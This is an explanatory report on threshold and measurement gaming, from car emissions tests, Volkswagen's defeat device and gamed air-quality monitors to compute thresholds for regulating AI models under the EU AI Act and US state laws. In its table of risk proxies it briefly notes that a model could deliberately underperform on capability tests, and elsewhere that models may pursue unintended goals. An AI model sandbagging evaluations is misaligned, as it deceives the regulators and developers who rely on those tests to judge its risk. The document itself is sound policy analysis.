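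Bunching also requires precise control. Japanese manufacturers could hit a target weight to within 10 kilograms. Where people have less control, they may leave a safety margin, and the excess of cases near the threshold spreads out until it looks like ordinary variation. If a target changes smoothly with size, as the American footprint targets do, manufacturers have a small incentive to make every car larger but no particular size at which to stop.

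When there are too few cases to fit a curve to, as with chips built to fit a limit, researchers can still follow individual products from before a rule to after it. In March 2007, Canada announced taxes and rebates based on fuel economy. This apparently surprised manufacturers, who had already designed that year's cars but could still adjust the next year's. Sallee and Slemrod found 71 models that had been just short of a better tax or rebate in 2007, and 56 of them had a different fuel economy rating in 2008. Of the models whose ratings changed, 26 were at or just past the next threshold, and only 3 were just short.

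## Emissions rules: gaming the measurement itself

A better fuel economy rating doesn't show whether a car burns less fuel on the road or only in the test. To find out, someone has to measure the car again in conditions its manufacturer hasn't prepared for. Researchers have checked official figures for cars and city air against fuel purchases, readings from portable exhaust analysers and satellite images. The discrepancies they found range from under 2% to a factor of about 40.

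### The laboratory and the road

Before 2017, the emissions test for new European cars was the New European Driving Cycle. A driver ran the car on rollers, like a treadmill, following a fixed schedule of speeds for about 20 minutes while instruments collected the exhaust. The carbon dioxide (CO2) in the exhaust shows how much fuel the engine burned. The rollers had to resist the wheels as much as the air and the road would, so testers also let the car coast on a track and recorded how quickly it slowed down.

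A fixed schedule makes cars comparable, but real drivers go faster, accelerate harder, climb hills and switch on the air conditioning. On-road emissions can therefore exceed the official figure even if the manufacturer doesn't cheat. Regulators could allow for a constant excess of, say, 15%, but if the excess grows from year to year, a lower official figure may not mean lower emissions.

Manufacturers had many ways to widen the gap between test and on-road results. *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2019) reports that they paid the companies that ran the tests, and that the rules did not expressly forbid them to submit a modified car. They could remove the side mirrors, tape over the seams in the bodywork and over-inflate the tyres, so that the car coasted further. They could also tune the engine to run efficiently at the exact speeds in the test schedule.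 The cars sold to customers had mirrors and untaped seams, so much of the saving measured in the test did not occur on the road.

### The gap in Europe

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, has tracked the gap between test and on-road CO2 emissions using data from a German website where drivers log their fuel use and mileage. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) reports that the average car from 2001 emitted 4% more CO2 on the road than in the test, and the average car from 2016 about 37% more.

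In between, fines and taxes had come to depend on the official figure. The EU announced binding CO2 limits in 2007 and phased them in between 2012 and 2015. Each manufacturer had to bring the average official emissions of the cars it sold below a limit, and none met its limit at the time of the announcement. If manufacturers had changed nothing, they would have faced an average fine of €1,250 per car. Many governments also began to tax cars based on their official emissions.

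Reynaert and Sallee examined 24 million fuel purchases by about 266,000 drivers in the Netherlands, most of them in company cars. Drivers paid by card and entered their mileage at the pump, so Reynaert and Sallee could calculate each car's real consumption from the litres bought and the distance driven since the last visit. Real consumption was roughly 12% above the official figure for models released around 2000 and almost 55% above it for models released in 2014. Official consumption fell from 6.2 litres per 100 kilometres for 2006 models to less than 4 for 2014 models. Over roughly the same period, real consumption fell only from about 6.5 litres to 5.9. Reynaert and Sallee conclude that about 65% of the apparent improvement was false.

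Drift could also widen the gap, for instance if traffic got worse. But Reynaert and Sallee compared older and newer models on the road in the same month, in the same traffic and weather. With this and other controls, the gap was still 41 percentage points larger for 2014 models than for models from 1998 or earlier. Adjusting for each car's age reduced the rise to 34 points. Company drivers who don't pay for their own fuel may drive less carefully than other people. This would affect the size of the gap but not its growth, unless their habits also changed.

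The main evidence linking the growing gap to the rule is timing, because the limits applied to every manufacturer at once and left no exempt group for comparison. The gap grew at all ten of the large brands compared. The campaign group Transport & Environment attributed most of the growth to loose test procedures, which it estimated accounted for 5 points of the gap in 2002 and 24 points in 2014.

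The EU began replacing the test in 2017 with one designed to be closer to real driving. For cars new in 2018, the ICCT found an average gap of 30% using results from the old test and about 8% using results from the new one. Drivers can't have changed their habits that much within a year, so a large part of the old gap came from the test and the way manufacturers prepared for it.

Since 2021, new cars with combustion engines have also had to carry meters that record all the fuel they use. Díaz and colleagues analysed readings from 7.8 million cars and found that, excluding plug-in hybrids, those registered in 2021 emitted 18% more than their official figure and those registered in 2023 emitted 19% more. The German website gives a gap of only 11% to 12% for those years. Its users mostly drive private cars, whereas company cars make up around 60% of new European registrations and tend to have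 larger gaps. Both sources show the gap growing slowly under the new test, although the website's figure levelled off in 2024.

### Who gained and who lost

Reynaert and Sallee argue that car buyers as a group gained from gaming, because honest compliance would have cost them more. Gaming still seems to have cost money for a buyer whose car is rated at 4 litres per 100 kilometres but uses 5.9, because the car will burn 285 litres more than expected over 15,000 kilometres.

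They don't count all of the unexpected fuel as a loss from gaming, because a buyer who knew the true figure might have chosen the same car. The loss arises when a false rating leads someone to choose the wrong car, or to buy a car when they otherwise wouldn't have. But gaming also keeps prices down. A manufacturer that can't game the test has to sell more of its efficient models, so it raises the prices of the models people prefer. In simulations of the European market, buyers gained about ten times as much from lower prices as they lost from bad choices.

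Without a rule, buyers lose on both counts, because a flattering rating leads them to choose badly and also lets the manufacturer charge more.

The result depends on how manufacturers would have complied honestly. In the simulations, they comply by changing which models they sell. If they could instead have fitted cheap technology that soon paid for itself in fuel savings, buyers would have gained less from gaming and might have been worse off.

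Gaming harmed everyone affected by climate change. Reynaert and Sallee value the emission cuts that existed only on paper at $1.2 billion a year across Europe between 2010 and 2014, at $40 per tonne of CO2. They don't claim that gaming was good for society, unless the limits were too strict to begin with. Honest manufacturers were also under pressure to join in. In the simulations, a company that games while its rivals don't gains about three times as much under a rule as it would without one.

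### Plug-in hybrids

Plug-in hybrids have a much larger gap, mostly because of an assumption in the official calculation. These cars can run on a battery charged from the mains or on an engine, so their official figure depends on the *utility factor*, the share of driving that regulators assume drivers do in battery mode. If a car emits nothing on its battery and *e* grams per kilometre on its engine, its official figure is

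(1 − *u*) × *e*,

where *u* is the utility factor. A car that emits 150 grams on its engine gets an official figure of 30 grams if regulators assume 80% electric driving. If its owner drives only 30% of the distance on the battery, it really emits 105 grams.

The fuel meters show that plug-in hybrids registered in 2021 emitted on average 265% more than their official figures. Those registered in 2023 emitted 401% more, or about five times the official figure. The European Environment Agency has since added cars registered in 2024 to its data. For these, Transport & Environment's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* gives averages of 145 grams per kilometre on the road and 24 in the test. Conventional cars emitted 169 grams on the road, so plug-in hybrids emitted only 14% less.

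This gap can arise without anyone tampering with a car because the error lies in the proxy, but manufacturers can still exploit it. The utility factor rises with the car's electric range, so a bigger battery lowers the official figure whether or not the owner plugs the car in. Between the 2023 and 2024 cars, the official average fell by about 15% while real emissions rose by 5%. A company that sells more of these cars can meet its limit with little change in what its customers emit.

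The EU had planned to tighten the utility factor from 29 November 2026. The European Commission now proposes to wait until 2030 for models with an electric range of at least 80 kilometres, according to Fakti.bg's *EU postpones stricter CO2 rules for plug-in hybrids*. Member states and the European Parliament can still object. The Commission argues that the delay will encourage manufacturers to build longer-range cars. Longer range would help if owners charge the cars, but so far official emissions figures have improved without a matching fall in emissions on the road.

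### Volkswagen's software

A car with taped seams is tested in a condition its buyer will never see. Volkswagen's diesel cars needed no such preparation, because their software detected the test from signs such as a steering wheel that stayed still while the wheels turned, and then ran the exhaust treatment at full strength. On the road the software cut the treatment back, so the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides, gases that irritate the lungs and help form smog.

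Engineers at West Virginia University discovered the discrepancy while working for the ICCT. They fitted portable exhaust analysers to three diesel cars and drove them on American roads. Thompson and colleagues reported in 2014 that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Both Volkswagens met the limit in the laboratory test on rollers. The third car, a BMW, stayed within the limit on most roads, so ordinary driving could not explain the Volkswagens' results.

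The road test showed that emissions were high, but not why. Volkswagen first blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a repair that did not solve the problem. It admitted the cheating in September 2015, after regulators had refused to approve its next diesel models. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said that nearly half a million cars in the United States were affected, with emissions up to 40 times the standard. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

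### Legal tuning and illegal devices

American and European law forbid *defeat devices*, which make a car's emissions controls less effective in normal driving. Manufacturers may still design a car with the test in mind, and a law against doing so would be hard to write. Some designs that do well in the test also save fuel on the road, such as the tyres manufacturers could fit to reduce the gas guzzler tax.

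The hard cases are emissions controls that work well under test conditions and poorly elsewhere, but have no software to recognise the test. Some diesel cars reduce their exhaust treatment in cold weather, which manufacturers say protects the engine. In 2022 the EU's highest court classed one such system as a defeat device because it worked fully only between 15 and 33 degrees Celsius, and temperatures in Europe are outside that range for much of the year.

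An English judge took a narrower view in July 2026, in a case that covers about 1.6 million claims against carmakers. She examined 20 sample vehicles and held that a defeat device must have an "intentional and/or impermissible purpose" of making the controls behave differently during the test, as Dawn's *Carmakers win first round in lawsuits over diesel emissions* (2026) reports. She rejected the claimants' argument that emissions should barely differ in and out of the test. She found no defeat device in the Ford, Renault and Nissan cars, but found one in some Mercedes, Peugeot and Citroën vehicles. Mondaq's *Dieselgate England* (2026) predicts appeals, and the judge also set out what she would have found under a broader definition.

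A test of purpose protects engineers who had a good reason for a design, but enforcing it depends on evidence of what they intended. A limit on the difference between laboratory and road results would be easier to check, though it could punish a company for the weather or its customers' driving. Neither would settle whether a legal design games the rule. A taped seam and a software switch are both measurement gaming, even if only the switch is illegal.

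### Monitors that ran one day in six

A whole city can also pollute less when its air is being measured. The EPA sets limits on fine particles in the air and uses local monitors to decide which counties meet them. In a county that fails, new factories must install the cleanest available equipment, and the county can eventually lose federal road funding. Many monitors use filters that staff must collect by hand, so to save money the EPA lets hundreds of sites sample the air only every sixth day, on dates it publishes a year in advance.

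In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used a satellite to measure particles on the other five days. The satellite passes over at about 10:30 each morning and records how much sunlight the particles block in squares of 10 by 10 kilometres. This is a rougher measure than a filter because it covers the whole column of air, but the errors should be similar on monitored and unmonitored days. A six-day cycle also moves through the days of the week, so weekend traffic can't explain a difference.

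Between 2001 and 2013, pollution near 1,193 monitoring sites was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. The gap exceeded 7% when the county's fine-particle level in the previous month had been above the annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre. There was almost no gap when recent air had been clean.

Zou also looked for the gap where nobody had a reason to create one. There was no gap at sites that measured every day, or at monitors that followed the six-day calendar but measured other pollutants with no legal limit. At 490 sites that closed, the gap was 2.1% while the monitor ran and disappeared afterwards. These comparisons make it very unlikely that the satellite or the weather caused the pattern.

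Even a 1.6% gap can matter near a limit. If particles on the ground follow the satellite reading, a monitor that runs only on the cleaner days understates the average by about 1.3%. A county with a true level of 15.1 micrograms would record 14.9 and pass. If the gap were 7% all year, a county could pass with a true level of 15.8.

Local governments probably contributed to the gap. They see the monitors' results and forecast the next day's air quality, while an individual factory usually has neither piece of information. Many also issue warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy when they expect bad air. Zou found that cities were 10% more likely to start such a warning on a monitored day. The difference amounts to only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, so it can explain only part of the gap. Large gaps were also more common in counties with many wood-products factories, which often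 run below full capacity and so may find it easier to cut production for a day.

Officials can also leave the most polluted days out of the record. Mu, Rubin and Zou, in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, compared gaps in monitors' data with local governments' own pollution alerts. A monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on alert days. They also examined more than 1,300 monitors across the country and found clusters of monitors with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. Every reading in such a record may be accurate, but the average is too low because the worst days are missing.

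### Chinese cities and "blue sky days"

In the 2000s, Chinese cities reported a daily air pollution index, and a day with an index of 100 or less counted as a "blue sky day". The central government used the number of blue sky days to judge cities, so officials had a strong reason to report more of them. Local staff ran the monitors and reported the results, so they could change the numbers.

Ghanem and Zhang (2014), in *Effortless Perfection*, tested cities' air-quality reports from 2001 to 2010 for a break at the cut-off of 100. A city can clean its air by closing factories, but wind and rain make it almost impossible for its readings to fall just below 100 day after day, so a cluster there points to false reporting. In about half the cities, the reports for coarse particles had a suspicious break at the cut-off. The suspicious reports tended to come on days when false reporting was hardest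 to detect.

This method needs no second instrument, but it detects only falsification that leaves a break in the distribution of readings. A city that understated every reading by 20% would have a smooth distribution and go undetected. Even a break is only indirect evidence, since nobody compared the reported readings with the true ones.

The government later replaced this system with automated monitors that sent their readings directly to Beijing. Cities switched on different dates, and *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compares reports from just before and just after each switch. Reported levels of coarse particles rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. Changing the monitors would not have made the air dirtier, which suggests that the earlier reports understated pollution.

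If the new readings were right, the old ones had been about 26% too low. A day with 200 micrograms of coarse particles per cubic metre would have appeared as 148, just under the 150 that corresponded to an index of 100. Some of the jump could come from technical differences between the instruments, which this comparison can't separate from deliberate under-reporting. But the jump was larger in poorer cities and in cities with dirtier air, and purely technical differences would not obviously vary with a city's income.

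Automated monitors still need people to look after them. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a 2026 conference paper, finds a clear drop in air pollution in cities around the time they signed other contracts with the firms that ran their monitors. The timing is suspicious, though such contracts could also have paid for work that made the air cleaner.

### Real improvement under a gamed rule

A rule can reduce pollution even if people game it, provided they also make some real changes. Official emissions from new European cars fell by 26% between 2009 and 2020, and Díaz and colleagues estimate that emissions on the road fell by 12%. For combustion and hybrid cars alone, ICCT (2024) found that official emissions fell by 19.5% between 2009 and 2022, and emissions on the road fell by 5.8%.

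These figures don't show how much of the real fall the rule caused. Without it, manufacturers might still have improved their engines, or they might have used the same technology to build faster and heavier cars.

Recent progress has come almost entirely from battery-electric cars. Between 2018 and 2023, average emissions fell by 28% in official tests but by only 15% on the road. Excluding cars with no tailpipe emissions, the falls were 16% in tests and 1% on the road. A battery-electric car emits nothing at the tailpipe in the test or on the road, so manufacturers can comply by selling more of them without creating a gap between official and actual tailpipe emissions.

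Some of the gaming of American air monitors also involved real reductions in pollution. When a monitor closed, pollution rose on the days it used to run and hardly changed on the others, which suggests that cities had been cutting pollution on monitored days without polluting more on other days to compensate. Residents breathed slightly cleaner air one day in six, but some counties may have avoided stricter rules that would have cleaned the air every day.

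False pollution readings in Chinese cities did not make the air cleaner, and they probably left people less protected from it. Greenstone and colleagues found that online searches for face masks and air filters increased after monitoring was automated.

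## Parameter counts and training compute as thresholds for AI

No instrument measures how dangerous an AI model is. Testers can try to find out what a finished model can do, but a regulator who wants developers to take precautions during training needs a figure available before the model exists. Lawmakers have tried using the model's parameter count and the amount of computation needed to train it, and have mostly settled on computation.

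### Parameters, tokens and operations

A language model predicts the next piece of a text by multiplying and adding a very large set of numbers. The numbers that training can adjust are the model's *parameters*. Training starts with random parameter values, has the model predict the next piece of a real text, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of *tokens*, which are words or parts of words.

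A *FLOP*, or floating-point operation, is one multiplication or addition of numbers with fractional parts. *Training compute* is the total number of operations used to train a model, not the speed at which they are performed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ a week. At that rate, 10,000 chips would need a little over five weeks to perform 10²⁵ operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). In practice they would take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

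*Inference compute* is what the model uses after training, each time it answers or acts.

A *dense* model uses all its parameters for every token. For such a model, engineers use the approximation

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

To make a prediction, the computer performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which are two of the six operations. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much work, which accounts for the other four. Answering a question requires only the two prediction operations, so inference uses more total computation than training once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. The approximation is usually a little low because it leaves out some work that grows with the length of text the model handles at once.

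### How the two proxies sort the same models

Suppose one regulator sets a threshold at 50 billion parameters and another at 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. The first two models below have the sizes Meta published for two of its 2024 models, and the third is invented.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Above 50 billion parameters? | Above 10²⁵ FLOP? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
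| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No |
| 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes |
| 20 billion | 100 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes |

The parameter line catches the 70-billion model and misses the 20-billion one, although the smaller model took almost twice as much compute to train.

A comparison of two DeepMind models suggests that compute is a better guide to capability than parameter count. In 2022 DeepMind trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. By the formula, the two took similar amounts of compute, about 6 × 10²³ FLOP for Chinchilla and 5 × 10²³ FLOP for Gopher. Chinchilla did better on most tests with a quarter of the parameters.

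Developers can also easily avoid a parameter threshold by substituting data for size. A developer planning a model with 60 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens could cut it to 49 billion parameters and train it on 18.4 trillion tokens, using about the same training compute. This change may cost the developer very little. Smaller models are cheaper to run, so the developer might have made it without any law.

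The parameter count is even less informative for *mixture-of-experts* models, which contain many separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small component that chooses a few of them for each token. Suppose a model has 400 billion parameters, uses only 40 billion for any one token, and is trained on 15 trillion tokens. The formula has to use the 40 billion active parameters, which gives 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A dense model with the same total size would need ten times as much compute to train on the same number of tokens. A law with a threshold of 50 billion parameters would have to specify whether the threshold applied to total or active parameters, since this model would be above it by total count and below it by active count.

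Developers can also *prune* a finished model by deleting parameters that contribute little. Heim and Koessler point out that this lowers the parameter count without necessarily making the model less capable or less risky.

### Parameter counts in law

Parameter counts still appear in regulation. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 included "at least tens of billions of parameters" in its definition of the models it was concerned with, but the reporting duty depended on compute. The EU's AI Act lists the number of parameters among the criteria for judging whether a model poses *systemic risk*, meaning large-scale risk from the most capable models. A recital, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's articles, treats a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, as having significant generality.

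The European Commission then turned that passage into a compute figure in its guidelines of July 2025. The guidelines treat training compute of 10²³ FLOP, together with the ability to generate text, speech, images or video, as an indication that a model is general-purpose. The Commission chose 10²³ because developers use roughly that much compute to train a billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. By the formula, that amount of data is about 17 trillion tokens.

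Training compute depends on both model size and the amount of training data, so a compute threshold makes a separate parameter threshold largely redundant. If developers balance parameters and data in the most efficient way for a given design, the training compute implies the number of parameters. If they don't, as with the 20-billion-parameter model in the table, the compute figure still includes the extra training.

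### The rules compared

| Rule | Line in training compute | Other tests | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The Commission can designate models below the line, and developers can contest the presumption above it | Duties began in August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Further duties for developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Yearly revenue above $500 million | Takes effect in January 2027 |
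| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Revoked in January 2025 |

In the EU, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can argue that the model's particular characteristics make it an exception, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument.

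Staying below 10²⁵ doesn't guarantee an exemption. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, based on criteria that include the model's capabilities, its data, its number of users and whether at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU use it. A developer that stops at 9.9 × 10²⁴ therefore gains less than it would under a purely numerical rule, provided it thinks the Commission might use this power. The Commission can also change the 10²⁵ figure without a new act of parliament, though its July 2025 guidelines kept it.

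Those guidelines add another threshold for companies that modify somebody else's model. A company generally takes on the same kind of duties as the original developer only if its modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that means more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Heim and Koessler found that *fine-tuning*, the further training that adapts a model to a task, usually took about 1% of the original compute. The largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model, took 14%. Fine-tuning would therefore rarely come near the threshold.

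California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, does not let regulators designate models that fall below its compute threshold. A model trained with 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the threshold, is not covered however capable it is. Developers of models above the threshold must publish a report when they release a model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. From 2027 a state department will recommend updates to the definitions each year, but only the legislature can change them.

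New York's legislature originally passed a bill with a threshold that combined 10²⁶ FLOP with a training cost of more than $100 million. The governor signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law and included the revenue test. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

Illinois's SB 315 has the same transparency requirements as the Californian and New York laws and adds third-party audits, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. The bill covers only the very largest developers. The Illinois House passed it unanimously in 2026, and Governor JB Pritzker said he would sign it.

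CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) finds that the strictest state proposals failed, while more modest ones that mirror existing industry practice became law. California's SB 1047, for example, set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and a cost test of $100 million, but imposed heavier duties than the laws that passed, including a requirement to be able to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because he thought a small specialised model could be as dangerous as the large ones it covered. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold.

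The 2023 federal executive order required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations to the government, along with their safety test results and the measures protecting the resulting models. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

### Which operations count

Two laws that use the same number can set different thresholds because they can count different things. Developers usually start with *pre-training*, a long training run on a large body of text. They then improve the model with fine-tuning and with *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens behaviour that scores well.

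Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pre-training. They argue that the statistical relationships that justify a compute threshold come from pre-training, and that the compute used afterwards is small. Fine-tuning also happens many times, often at other companies, so someone would have to keep remeasuring the model.

The EU and California both count more than pre-training compute towards their thresholds. A recital of the AI Act includes compute used for anything intended to improve the model before release, including generating synthetic training data, and California's SB 53 includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If a developer uses 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training and 4 × 10²⁴ for reinforcement learning, the total of 1.2 × 10²⁵ puts the model above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, but it would be below the threshold if only pre-training counted.

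The broader count now looks like the better choice. In July 2025 the AI company xAI said the reinforcement learning for its model Grok 4 was on the scale of pre-training, so the later stages are no longer always small. If the law left them out, developers could also move work from pre-training into reinforcement learning to stay below the threshold. The Commission's one-third rule answers only part of the practical objection about repeated fine-tuning.

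Heim and Koessler also think the exact method of counting is not critical, because the compute used in the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. That is reasonable for a developer far from the threshold, but less so for one that expects to use about 10²⁵ FLOP, since a 20% disagreement over what to include could decide whether the duties apply.

Thresholds on training compute don't count the compute used for inference. A developer who lets a model write 100,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers, instead of 1,000, uses about a hundred times as much compute on the answer. The model may then solve much harder problems, but its training compute stays the same.

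### The case for compute as a first filter

The case for compute thresholds rests partly on *scaling laws*, the fairly regular patterns researchers have observed in how a model's *loss* falls as training compute increases. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text. Models with lower loss tend to do better at useful tasks, and more capable models can do more harm if somebody misuses them or if they pursue goals their developers didn't intend. People also rely more on capable models, so a failure affects more people.

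The links from compute to loss, from loss to capability, and from capability to risk are all loose, and Heim and Koessler themselves call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". Some abilities get worse with scale before they improve, and others seem to appear suddenly. Risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself. As an illustration, if each link had a correlation of 0.8 and there were no other connections between the variables, compute and risk would have a correlation of only about 0.5.

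They defend it on practical grounds. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, because it has to plan the chips and the budget. The regulator can therefore require good security during training, when a thief could already copy the model. Training cost also rises with compute. At their 2024 prices, the final training run cost about $7 million for 10²⁵ operations and $70 million for 10²⁶, not including staff or earlier experiments, so a high threshold exempts most small developers.

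Outsiders can also check training compute. A company that rents out computers knows how much computing a customer has used without seeing the model or its data. Its records could give the regulator a figure that the regulated company didn't produce, as fuel purchases did for Dutch cars. The check is weaker for a developer that owns its data centres.

Heim and Koessler compared compute with other possible proxies:

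| Proxy | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of circumvention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of parameters | Low to medium | High | Medium |
| Training compute | Medium | High | High |
| Tests of capability | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium |
| Estimates of risk | High | Low | Medium |

These are their own first-pass judgements, not measurements. Capability tests get a low mark because a developer could choose easy tests or build a model that does badly on them, and a model could underperform on purpose. It is also hard to prove that a model lacks an ability, since a tester who fails to get instructions for a weapon out of it may just have asked in the wrong way.

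Heim and Koessler rate compute highly, but their rating assumes that the training method stays fixed. A developer who uses the same method with less compute gets a weaker and less risky model, so avoiding the rule this way still partly serves the rule's purpose. A developer who finds a better method can reduce compute and keep the capability. Heim and Koessler class this as ordinary progress instead of circumvention. The distinction matters for judging a company's intentions, but the regulator misses the model whether or not the developer meant to avoid the rule.

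They conclude that compute should decide which models are examined more closely, while capability tests and risk assessments should decide what precautions a developer must take. A cruder proxy should trigger duties that are less burdensome and easier to reverse. If crossing the threshold only means notifying the regulator and running some tests, the developer of a harmless model loses some time and money, but a ban at the same threshold would be much harder to defend.

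This makes Newsom's two decisions understandable, whatever his actual reasons were. The proxy was equally crude in both bills, but SB 53 imposed much lighter requirements.

### The case against

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing fast. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed a year later with less than a twentieth of the parameters. Llama had more training data, but the formula still gives it only about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a fifth of Falcon's 3.8 × 10²⁴.

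She adds that developers can improve a finished model by giving it tools or more time to reason, which adds little or nothing to its training compute. Heim and Koessler accept that these improvements can match the gains from as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute. But in 2024 they expected a model with far more pre-training to stay ahead, partly because some of these methods work better on larger models.

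Hooker's examples are strong evidence against a fixed number meant to represent a fixed level of danger, but weaker evidence against using compute to identify the leading models at a given time. Falcon and Llama were a year apart, and their developers used different data and methods. When one company trains several models in the same year, those trained with more compute will usually be more capable. Hooker suggests thresholds that change as the field advances and combine several measures.

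Heim and Koessler reply that she pays too little attention to what the thresholds are for. A rule that only selects models for testing can tolerate many false positives but fewer false negatives, because nobody has to test a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. Their reply therefore works better against the complaint that compute thresholds catch harmless models than against the complaint that they miss dangerous ones.

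In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), the policy analyst Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies that meet a test such as yearly spending on AI research and development, rather than using individual models as the trigger. They argue that much of the risk comes from what a company does across all its work, including how it guards its secrets and uses unreleased models internally. The size of one training run also becomes a weaker guide to what a company can do as developers put more compute into reinforcement learning and inference. A spending test would spare small firms more directly than a compute threshold does, but either could miss a cheap model with dangerous abilities.

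Most people on both sides agree that a fixed threshold will go out of date. The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a legal think tank, made this point in comments on a draft report for California. A threshold may eventually cover models that everybody considers harmless. It may also miss dangerous ones, because developers find more efficient methods, let models reason for longer or use *distillation*, training a small model to imitate a larger one. Both errors can happen at once. LawAI warned that legislators would probably leave out a way to update the figure unless somebody pressed for it.

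It is harder to agree on whether to raise or lower the threshold. As training becomes more efficient, the same amount of compute produces a more capable model, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But efficiency also lets smaller companies train capable models, so a lower threshold would cover many more of them. If tests show that models above the threshold are safe, it should be raised. Cheaper chips are a reason to raise it only if the regulator wants to limit the number of companies covered, because a computing operation adds the same capability whatever it costs.

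The AI Act leaves this choice partly open. It defines the relevant capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler take this to mean that the threshold should rise as the leading models advance. If the compute used to train those models grows fourfold a year, it will reach a hundred times a fixed threshold about 3.3 years after crossing it. But a model that seemed dangerous in 2023 doesn't become harmless because a stronger one exists. Raising the threshold is right if the danger comes from a model being ahead of everyone's defences, but wrong if it comes from an absolute ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon that society still can't stop.

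### The dispute over a federal line of 10²⁵

In June 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, proposed US federal obligations for AI developers that would use the EU's compute threshold. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) would cover a developer only if it trains models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and also either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Covered developers would have to test for catastrophic risks, publish a risk report every six months and let an independent evaluator examine their models.

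Anthropic bases the compute figure on its current understanding of what it takes to train a potentially dangerous model, and adds the financial tests to single out very large developers. It thinks the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall, so it proposes reviewing the criteria at least once a year and perhaps adopting a threshold based on capabilities later.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticised the proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. In October he wrote on X that a draft bill from Anthropic would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports. He criticised the threshold again on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold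 Could Raise Costs* (2026), leading models now use about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the threshold. Sacks argued that rules meant for those models would also reach smaller and independent developers, and that rich companies could absorb the cost more easily.

A compute threshold alone could cover well-funded start-ups, since they can afford a training run of 10²⁵ operations, which cost about $7 million at 2024 prices. Fixed compliance costs also favour large companies. If testing and audits cost $5 million a year, they would take 1% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million and 0.05% for one that earns $10 billion.

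But the June proposal also includes a financial test. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and a $100 million research budget would be exempt even if it trained a model with 10²⁶ FLOP. Sacks's objection applies to the proposal only for companies that are large or may become large. It would be much stronger against a bill that set a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP without a financial test.

With the financial tests in place, the choice between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ affects fewer companies than the debate over it would lead one to expect. A developer that spends $1 billion a year on AI research can easily afford a $7 million training run, so nearly every such developer would be above 10²⁵. The lower threshold would mainly exempt companies that earn a lot from AI products but build them on other people's models. A threshold of 10²⁶ would also exempt rich developers that train efficiently enough to stay below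 it, and some capable recent models may have been trained this way. This is the main reason to prefer the lower threshold. The main reason to prefer the higher one is that it would exempt large companies that train modest models for their own products.

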